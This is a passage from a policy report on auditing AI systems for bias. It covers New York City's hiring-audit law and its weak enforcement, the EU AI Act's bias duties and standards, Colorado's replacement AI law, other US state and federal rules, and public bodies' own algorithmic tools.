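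The city forbids auditors to infer missing ethnicity data from other information, such as applicants' names. This avoids the distortions that inferred race can cause, but the data remain missing. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish limits like these, along with the selection rate among applicants whose ethnicity is unknown. Employers already have that rate, since they know whom they interviewed even if they don't know the person's ethnicity.

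### How the city enforced the law

The department had little enthusiasm for policing algorithms. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She added that the department had received few complaints and would continue its "education-first approach".

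A low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are complying. The department asks people who complain for the name and type of the tool, and applicants who never received a notice will rarely know either. An employer that fails to notify applicants therefore also makes complaints less likely.

#### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt describe the findings in more detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which has an interest in stricter enforcement because it sells these audits. The firm produced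 a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample.

The state's auditors tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's information line. Most of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of the violation. A company blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that three of the 12 calls were routed correctly and that there were two real complaints in two years.

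In the most telling test, the state's auditors examined 32 companies whose audits the department had already reviewed. The department had found one problem, according to the blog post. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication. Some of these may have had an innocent explanation. The companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so they had at least tried to comply. The comparison leaves out employers that published nothing, which could have committed more serious breaches.

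The department also hardly used its formal investigation procedures or the technical expertise that the city's Office of Technology and Innovation could have supplied for reviewing audits. It didn't routinely check whether employers had renewed their audits each year.

#### The city's reply

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, closer reviews of audits, and checks on annual renewal. But it declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had identified.

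The department's refusal to look for violations matters most. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller later concluded that it allows proactive enforcement. The law's text at least partly supports the Comptroller, since it lets the city's lawyers go to court over a violation without a complaint. Waiting for complaints was therefore largely a choice, though an understandable one given the department's small budget.

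#### Enforcement in 2026

Samuel Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026, and the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, gave the department more money and staff. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale warns clients that it expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

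It is less clear that hiring audits are a priority. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that the AI rule the department proposed in October 2026 concerns customer-service chatbots. *Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. Neither measure changes what a hiring audit must contain.

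### What employers and auditors object to

Employers have complained mainly about delay and complexity. NYU Langone, a large hospital group, told the department in January 2023 that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year and couldn't process them without data analytics. It feared that waiting ten business days after each notice would leave nursing jobs empty. The department's answers largely resolve this concern, because an employer can post one general notice on its website and, ten business days later, use the tool for any vacancy. The complaint about complexity is stronger. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) cites the Comptroller's audit and new state rules elsewhere as signs that employers are finding it harder to comply.

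Employers, not vendors, are also responsible for auditing software that employers usually lease and can't inspect. The vendor may be outside the city's jurisdiction. An employer that publishes a poor result gets no protection from a discrimination claim, while a competitor that publishes nothing risks, at worst, a modest fine that the city seldom imposes.

In the same round of comments, a member of the public objected that recruiters who glance at a CV for ten seconds may be biased too, and that nobody audits them. This is a fair criticism of any law that covers only software, since an applicant who avoids an audited tool has no figures on the human reviewers used instead. It supports measuring recruiters' decisions as well, but it doesn't excuse a poor audit of the software.

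In interviews cited by Gerchick and colleagues, auditors said they struggled to get the data they needed and worried that the law's vagueness would let less scrupulous companies pick favourable results. Another commenter told the department that auditing was becoming an industry with its own commercial interests and needed regulation as much as the software did. The final rule barred financial ties between auditors and the companies they audit but set no professional standards.

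### Faults in the law and faults in its execution

The table separates faults in the Council's law and the department's rule from faults in how people carried them out. Several of the remedies come from Gerchick and colleagues.

| Fault | Source | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A bad result has no consequence | Law | Require a repair, a justification or an end to the tool's use |
| No figures for age or disability | Law and rule | Add other groups that anti-discrimination law protects |
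| No central collection of audits | Law and rule | Make employers file audits with the city, and keep old ones public |
| Coverage depends on the weight an employer gives a score | Rule | Cover any score that affects who advances |
| Ratios at the median, from pooled or invented data | Rule | Require results from the employer's own applicants at its real cut-off, and standards for test data |
| Ratios above 1 and missing dates | Employers and auditors | Check each audit when the employer files it |
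| Lost complaints and missed violations | Department | Train staff, use the city's technical experts and inspect employers without waiting for a complaint |

Better enforcement alone would produce more audits with fewer errors, but an employer could still lawfully publish pooled results that reveal little about its own hiring, or keep using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.33.

Gerchick and colleagues also want employers to register an audit before they start using a covered tool. This would help, but an employer that considers its tool exempt would still register nothing, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it was right. The city could fix this by requiring every large employer to file a short statement of which hiring software it uses, how much weight it gives the output, and why the software does or doesn't need an audit. The department could then check a sample of the exemptions, which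 it can't do now because employers don't have to declare them.

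## What other regulators and organisations have adopted

A rule on unfair AI can go through four stages: somebody adopts it, it starts to apply, an authority enforces it, and a company or public body changes a system because of it. New York City's hiring law has applied since 2023, but the city has barely enforced it, and the law doesn't require employers to change a tool with bad results. Many other rules are at an earlier stage. The table shows the stage each rule had reached in December 2026.

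| Rule | Adopted | Applies from | What it asks about groups | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | 2024, amended 2026 | 2 December 2027 | A search for bias in the data, and tests against thresholds the provider sets | Usually the provider |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems built into products | 2024, amended 2026 | 2 August 2028 | The same | Whoever checks the product under its own safety law |
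| Colorado's first AI law | 2024 | Never applied | Care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, and impact assessments | Companies, reporting to the attorney general |
| Colorado's replacement law | May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Nothing beyond existing discrimination law | Attorney general |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | 2025 | 1 January 2027 | No published group results | State privacy regulator |
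| California's employment regulations | 2025 | October 2025 | No unlawful discriminatory effect | State civil rights agency and courts |
| Illinois's employment law | 2024 | January 2026 | No discriminatory effect | State human rights agency and courts |
| US federal order on "unbiased AI" | July 2025 | Through purchasing contracts | Truthful and politically neutral output | The agencies that buy the models |
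| Canada's directive on automated decisions | 2019 | April 2020 | A test for unintended bias before launch | The department that uses the system, with peer review above the lowest risk level |

The EU's high-risk duties, Colorado's new law and California's privacy rules don't apply yet, so no authority has enforced them. Companies may already be preparing for these rules, but their effects are not yet known.

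### What the EU asks providers to do about bias

The AI Act puts most of its duties on providers of high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, lending, education and public benefits. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that this year's reform kept the main duties on bias.

Under Article 10, a provider must examine its data for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and must take suitable measures against them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. The provider must also address its assumptions about what the data measure. The makers of the health-cost algorithm would therefore have had to consider whether a year's medical spending reflects medical need. That duty would have mattered more in their case than the duty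 to use representative data, because the software was biased even though its data accurately described the spending of Black and White patients.

Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. This is close to the audit criterion described earlier, because the measure and the pass mark are fixed in advance, but the provider chooses both. The article doesn't mention impact ratios, false positive rates or any other fairness measure.

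Suppose a company sells the hiring software that the bank uses. The company could use the impact ratio between women and men as its metric, set a threshold of 0.8, and record a pass at 0.92. The ratio of 0.60 for women aged 50 or over would not appear in the file. An authority could object, since EU law also forbids age discrimination at work, but it would first have to investigate to find that ratio.

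Article 9 also limits the provider's duty to risks it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The risk that remains must be "acceptable". The article doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable, so in practice it will usually be the provider.

The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has lighter duties. It must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative, monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider if it seems to endanger people's rights. The provider's instructions must report performance on specific groups only "when appropriate", so a buyer who wants those figures would do better to require them in the contract.

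Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months, so an auditor who wants a year of decisions should ask for longer storage well before the audit begins.

#### The fundamental-rights assessment

Some deployers must also assess how certain high-risk systems would affect people's fundamental rights before first using them. Article 27 of the EU AI Act covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A bank would have to assess its credit-scoring software but probably not its hiring software, although rejected job applicants also lose an important opportunity.

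The deployer must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harms they face. It must also describe how humans will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the national authority, using a questionnaire that the EU's AI Office will draw up. In similar cases, it may reuse an earlier assessment or one by the provider.

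Article 27 requires an impact assessment rather than an audit, and the deployer doesn't have to calculate anything or consult the people affected. A guide by the Danish Institute for Human Rights and a partner organisation recommends both consultation and public transparency, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. Amsterdam assessed Smart Check's impact before its pilot and went beyond Article 27 by consulting welfare clients three times, but the model still treated groups unequally in real use.

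#### How much is self-assessment

The Act lists eight areas of stand-alone high-risk uses. In seven of them, including employment, education and public benefits, the provider must assess its own system, without an outside body. In the eighth, biometrics, which includes face recognition, the provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied the official standards or specifications. Otherwise it needs an outside "notified body" to assess the system. AI built into products such as medical devices goes through the usual checks for those products.

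For hiring software, a single company chooses the fairness measure, sets the threshold, runs the test, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and declares that the system conforms. Authorities can still investigate afterwards. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the reform also gives the AI Office sole charge of some systems, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and lets the office recover its costs when it finds a breach.

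One practical argument for self-assessment is that few outside bodies are ready to judge thousands of AI systems, and a rushed outside check could be as empty as some of New York's audits. The Act lets the European Commission later require outside assessment in the other seven areas, but the Commission must first consider how well self-assessment has protected people's rights and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. To judge how well rights have been protected, the Commission will need independent audits of self-assessed systems, which the Act's provisions on self-assessment don't provide for.

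#### The delay

Providers of stand-alone high-risk systems originally had to comply by 2 August 2026, but now have 16 more months. In the amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council explain that delays in technical standards and national governments' preparations had made compliance harder than expected. They maintain that the change doesn't reduce the level of protection.

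Whether the duties apply also depends on when a system goes on the market. According to Orrick, a system on the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the high-risk requirements only if somebody substantially modifies it after that date. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 could thus avoid them for as long as it makes only small changes. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

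The same regulation calls detecting and correcting bias "a substantial public interest", but its wider permission to use sensitive data does not carry a duty to look for bias.

### The unfinished standard on bias

The AI Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed and approved the standard and had it listed in the EU's Official Journal.

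The most important standard here is prEN 18283, on managing bias in AI systems. It covers bias in data and from design choices, and is meant to define concepts, measures and requirements. Work began in November 2024. ETUC reports that in early 2026 the drafting group hoped to send it to the Commission by mid-June. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's page for the project, lists the English text as a draft dated November 2026. A companion standard on datasets, prEN 18284, is meant to supply measures of how representative data are. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an official overview from Luxembourg, still listed it as under development in July.

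EN 18286, a related standard on how providers should manage quality under the AI Act, gives some idea of how long the rest may take. A draft failed to get enough support from national standards bodies in a January 2026 vote and drew 1,288 comments. The bodies approved a revised version in June, but iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry, still listed it as "Not Harmonized" under the Act. At a similar pace, the bias standard might win approval around the middle of 2027. That would leave the Commission a few months to review it before the high-risk duties begin, and providers even less time to use it.

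#### Whose idea of bias

The draft's scope is a harder problem than its timing. DIN's summary describes the draft as addressing bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". But some disparities come from the specification itself. The health-cost software predicted spending, as its makers had specified, and DUO's profile gave students extra risk points for the reasons its designers intended. A provider might read the standard as covering only departures from its own specification. The summary also places the standard "in the context of the AI Act", which should mean that it covers illegal discrimination, whether or not anyone intended it. The final wording needs to make this clear.

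Critics also question whether standards bodies should settle such matters. *Standardised bias?*, a policy article on the European bodies' role in the AI Act, raises doubts about feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights. Choosing a fairness measure is a decision about values, as Amsterdam's experience showed, and engineers and company representatives have no special authority to make it. The work is also hard for outsiders to follow because, according to ETUC, ongoing projects are confidential. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, part of an inquiry into how the Commission oversees this process, the European Ombudsman thanks the Commission for its constructive engagement and detailed answers.

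The defence of relying on standards is that somebody has to turn "sufficiently representative" into a procedure, and legislators are badly placed to do it. If the standards are late or "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns", the Act lets the Commission write common specifications itself, unless a suitable standard is about to be listed. Even a good standard might let each provider set its own pass mark, which would be sensible as long as the provider had to publish the mark and give its reasons.

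### Colorado's repeal

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law on the use of AI in important decisions. It required developers and deployers to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and carry out impact assessments, and companies had to report to the state's attorney general. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, reports that the governor signed the law with "reservations" and that efforts to amend it failed twice in 2025.

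Colorado replaced the law in the spring of 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect on 30 June. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April, arguing that parts of the law violated free speech and equal protection, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce the law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 14 May the governor signed the replacement, which had support from both parties.

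Industry critics had objected to the first law's broad scope, its cost to Colorado businesses and uncertainty about how to comply, according to the legal blog Byte Back. EPIC opposed the repeal because it removed what the group considered important safety and testing requirements. The duties never applied, so there is no evidence of what they would have cost or whether they would have reduced discrimination.

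#### What the new law requires

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. This definition is much wider than New York City's. Of the two banks, the one that gave a program's score 40% of the weight needs an audit in New York and the one that gave it 30% does not, but Colorado's law would almost certainly cover both.

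Under the law, a deployer must tell people beforehand that it uses the technology. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the technology played. The person can then request a human review, correct wrong data, and ask for details such as the software's name and version and the kinds of personal data it used.

If the bank with the 0.60 ratio hired in Colorado, each of the 176 rejected women aged 50 or over would receive such an explanation, but it wouldn't show her that the software had selected 12% of older women and 20% of younger men. Applicants can use an explanation of a single decision to find errors such as a wrong date of birth or a missing diploma, but not to detect a pattern across hundreds of applicants.

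The developer must give deployers a list of the software's known limitations and risks. That presumably includes any disparity the developer has measured, so the law requires less disclosure from developers that never test for disparities than from those that test and find them.

The rules on human review are more promising. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the underlying evidence, and must not simply defer to the software. Those conditions address the weakness of human review in the health-cost programme and at DUO. But a deployer only has to offer a review when someone asks, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer with 100,000 rejected applicants will probably argue that it can't review them all.

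The law also excludes technology for fraud prevention. It might therefore not apply to a system like Smart Check, which selected welfare applications for investigation, although it otherwise covers welfare benefits.

#### Liability and enforcement

Existing laws against discrimination still apply. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), developers and deployers share liability according to their fault and can't shift it to each other by contract. A developer isn't liable if the deployer used the software in a way the developer never intended. Sharing liability improves on New York's arrangement, where employers must have software audited even though they often can't inspect it.

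Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. If a company can fix a violation, it normally has 60 days to do so, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. That is reasonable for a missing notice, but a later fix does little for an applicant if someone else got the job in the meantime.

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. Business and consumer groups both asked for changes to the October draft. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months after the final rules appear and for a published estimate of what they will cost businesses. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objects that this statement isn't binding and doesn't define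 those words. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

The business lobby is right that companies need to know what is expected of them. But a promise to pursue only intentional violations would worry anyone who wants to know about bias, because employers who have never checked how their software treats people are unlikely to break the rules on purpose.

### California and Illinois

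California's privacy rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's law. They apply only where the technology substantially replaces human decision-making, DLA Piper notes, and they don't cover insurance or public benefits. A business must let people opt out of the automated decision unless it lets them appeal to a human. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that many systems will fall outside the rules because the underlying privacy law applies only to certain businesses. If the bank's recruiters weigh the system's score against other evidence, the bank would probably be covered in Colorado but not in California.

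California's separate employment regulations, in force since October 2025, bear more directly on audits. They confirm that an employer can break discrimination law by using an automated system that puts a protected group at an unlawful disadvantage. In a lawsuit, the court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what it did about the results. Employers must also keep the relevant data for four years. The regulations give employers a reason to carry out a serious audit, though they don't require one. In New York City, by contrast, an employer that publishes a bad result mostly gives evidence to anyone who sues it.

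An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective from January 2026, bars employers from using AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. It also bars them from using postal codes as a stand-in for such a group, and requires them to tell workers and applicants that they use AI. Applicants don't have to prove that the discrimination was intentional. However, the law doesn't require audits, and a discriminatory effect is hard to detect from the single decision a rejected applicant sees.

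### Two federal policies on bias

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission continued that policy this December by repealing its selection guidelines. The administration argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to balance their workforce by race instead of choosing workers on merit.

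Civil rights groups reply that disparate-impact law is often the only remedy for discrimination that nobody can prove was deliberate. Their case is particularly strong for AI. The health-cost algorithm ranked sicker Black patients below healthier White ones without anyone having to intend harm, so a test of intent would have found nothing. Supporters of the retreat are right that an employer that fears a low impact ratio could adjust scores by race, which can itself be illegal. A better response is to look for the cause of the gap, as a competent audit does.

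The federal government has meanwhile addressed a different kind of bias. An order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles": they should answer factual questions truthfully, including historical ones, and be politically neutral. One of the order's stated reasons is that a model had changed the race or sex of historical figures, the fault that embarrassed Google in 2024. The order presents diversity, equity and inclusion as the main ideology to keep out of these models.

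The historical errors were real, and a public agency has good reason to want accurate answers. Neutrality is harder to test than accuracy because the order sets no measure or pass mark for it, so a supplier can't tell in advance whether an answer on affirmative action, for example, would count as neutral. Suppliers might respond by removing corrections for stereotypes along with errors like Google's. An auditor could reduce that risk by testing facts and contested values separately, as the research on difference awareness suggests.

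Together, the two policies reverse the usual priorities of fairness auditing in the US. Federal agencies are paying less attention to whom decision systems select for jobs and more to the content generative systems produce about groups. A further executive order challenges state AI laws and argues that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. Colorado has since dropped the ban.

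### Public bodies that use AI themselves

New York City requires private employers to publish audits of their hiring software, but it doesn't have a complete list of the AI tools its own agencies use. In 2023, State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" in a sample of city agencies, including police, schools and child welfare. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (Route Fifty, September 2026) covers his follow-up, which found that the city had only partly carried out his recommendations by April.

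The city had defined AI, published preliminary guidance on generative systems, set up a steering committee and begun a process for assessing risks. But that process was still voluntary or advisory, agencies chose which tools to report, and the public had no formal way to raise concerns. A spokesperson replied that the city's latest annual report listed a record number of tools. The longer list is welcome, but it doesn't show how many tools are missing.

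The follow-up examined management, so it doesn't establish whether any of the tools treats people unfairly. It does show that the city would struggle to find out, because nobody can audit a tool that isn't on the list. City law required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to evaluate agencies' tools and handle complaints. By September the city had budgeted for six posts but announced little else.

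Canada's federal government has had such rules for longer. Before a department uses software to make or support a decision about someone's rights or benefits, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. This questionnaire assigns the project to one of four risk levels. The department must also test for unintended bias. The immigration department, for example, has published its answers for a system that sorts applications for visitor visas. Outsiders can therefore see that the system exists and what the department believes about it, but they depend on the department's own answers, which can't include disparities that nobody has measured.

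Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to flag suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. The department's internal analysis of February 2024 found statistically significant disparities linked to age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department kept the model, arguing that a person always makes the final decision. It released the analysis only after campaigners made a freedom-of-information request, and it blacked out details of which groups the model flagged too often.

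The Dutch government reacted very differently to the findings about DUO, with an apology and compensation. Both audits found unequal treatment, so their results don't explain the contrast. In the Netherlands, journalists had already made the pattern public, outside auditors published their figures, and the country had recently been through a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. Two cases can't prove what made the difference, but they fit the wider evidence that a finding has more effect when the public can read it.

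### Company reports and certificates

Developers of large models also publish results on bias, mostly by choice. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 includes the test in which users have typically male or female names. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, gives results for political even-handedness and for BBQ, the American benchmark of stereotypes. These reports are much more useful for comparing versions of one company's model than for comparing companies, because each company chooses its own tests.

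They also leave large gaps for users outside the US. BBQ, for instance, has no category for caste, so a model could get a perfect score and still link a caste with crime.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI work, and other large technology companies hold certificates for some of their services. Such a certificate covers a company's procedures, not its models' results. It also won't establish compliance with EU law, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not intended to become a harmonised standard under the AI Act, according to ETUC. European standards bodies wrote EN 18286 for that purpose, since the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights.

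A customer who wants evidence of fairness should therefore ask for test results as well as a certificate.

### Culture in binding rules

None of the rules in the table requires anyone to test how a system portrays a culture. Among the general laws, the AI Act comes closest. Article 10 requires a high-risk system's data to take account of the geographical, behavioural and other features of the setting where people will use the system. A company that trained hiring software on German job applications and sold it in Finland would have to consider whether the data suit Finland's different schools, qualifications and career paths.

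This duty covers whether the software works properly in Finland, not whether it depicts Finns fairly. It is also easy to satisfy, because a provider that has trained and tested its system on data from the intended setting is presumed to comply. Local data can still contain local prejudice. Software trained on a country's past hiring decisions would suit local conditions but would also reproduce any tendency its employers had to reject a minority.

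Most portrayals fall outside these laws. An image generator for a tourist office is not normally a high-risk system under the AI Act. Colorado's law covers decisions about people and expressly excludes advertising, search and most general-purpose chatbots. The US order on unbiased AI covers model outputs, but it applies to federal purchases and calls for accuracy and neutrality, not for portrayals that the people concerned would recognise.

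There are reasons to be wary of filling this gap by law. A government that decides how its country's culture should be portrayed might insist on the flattering picture that some Pakistani workshop participants expected ambassadors to want, and leave out minorities it doesn't want shown. Free-speech law would also be an obstacle in some countries, as xAI's lawsuit against a much narrower rule suggests.

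Buyers have more freedom. The tourist office can write its criterion into the contract and refuse to pay for a generator that fails. The federal order shows that governments already use purchasing this way. A school system, museum or public broadcaster could do the same, using a test that suppliers can read before they bid.
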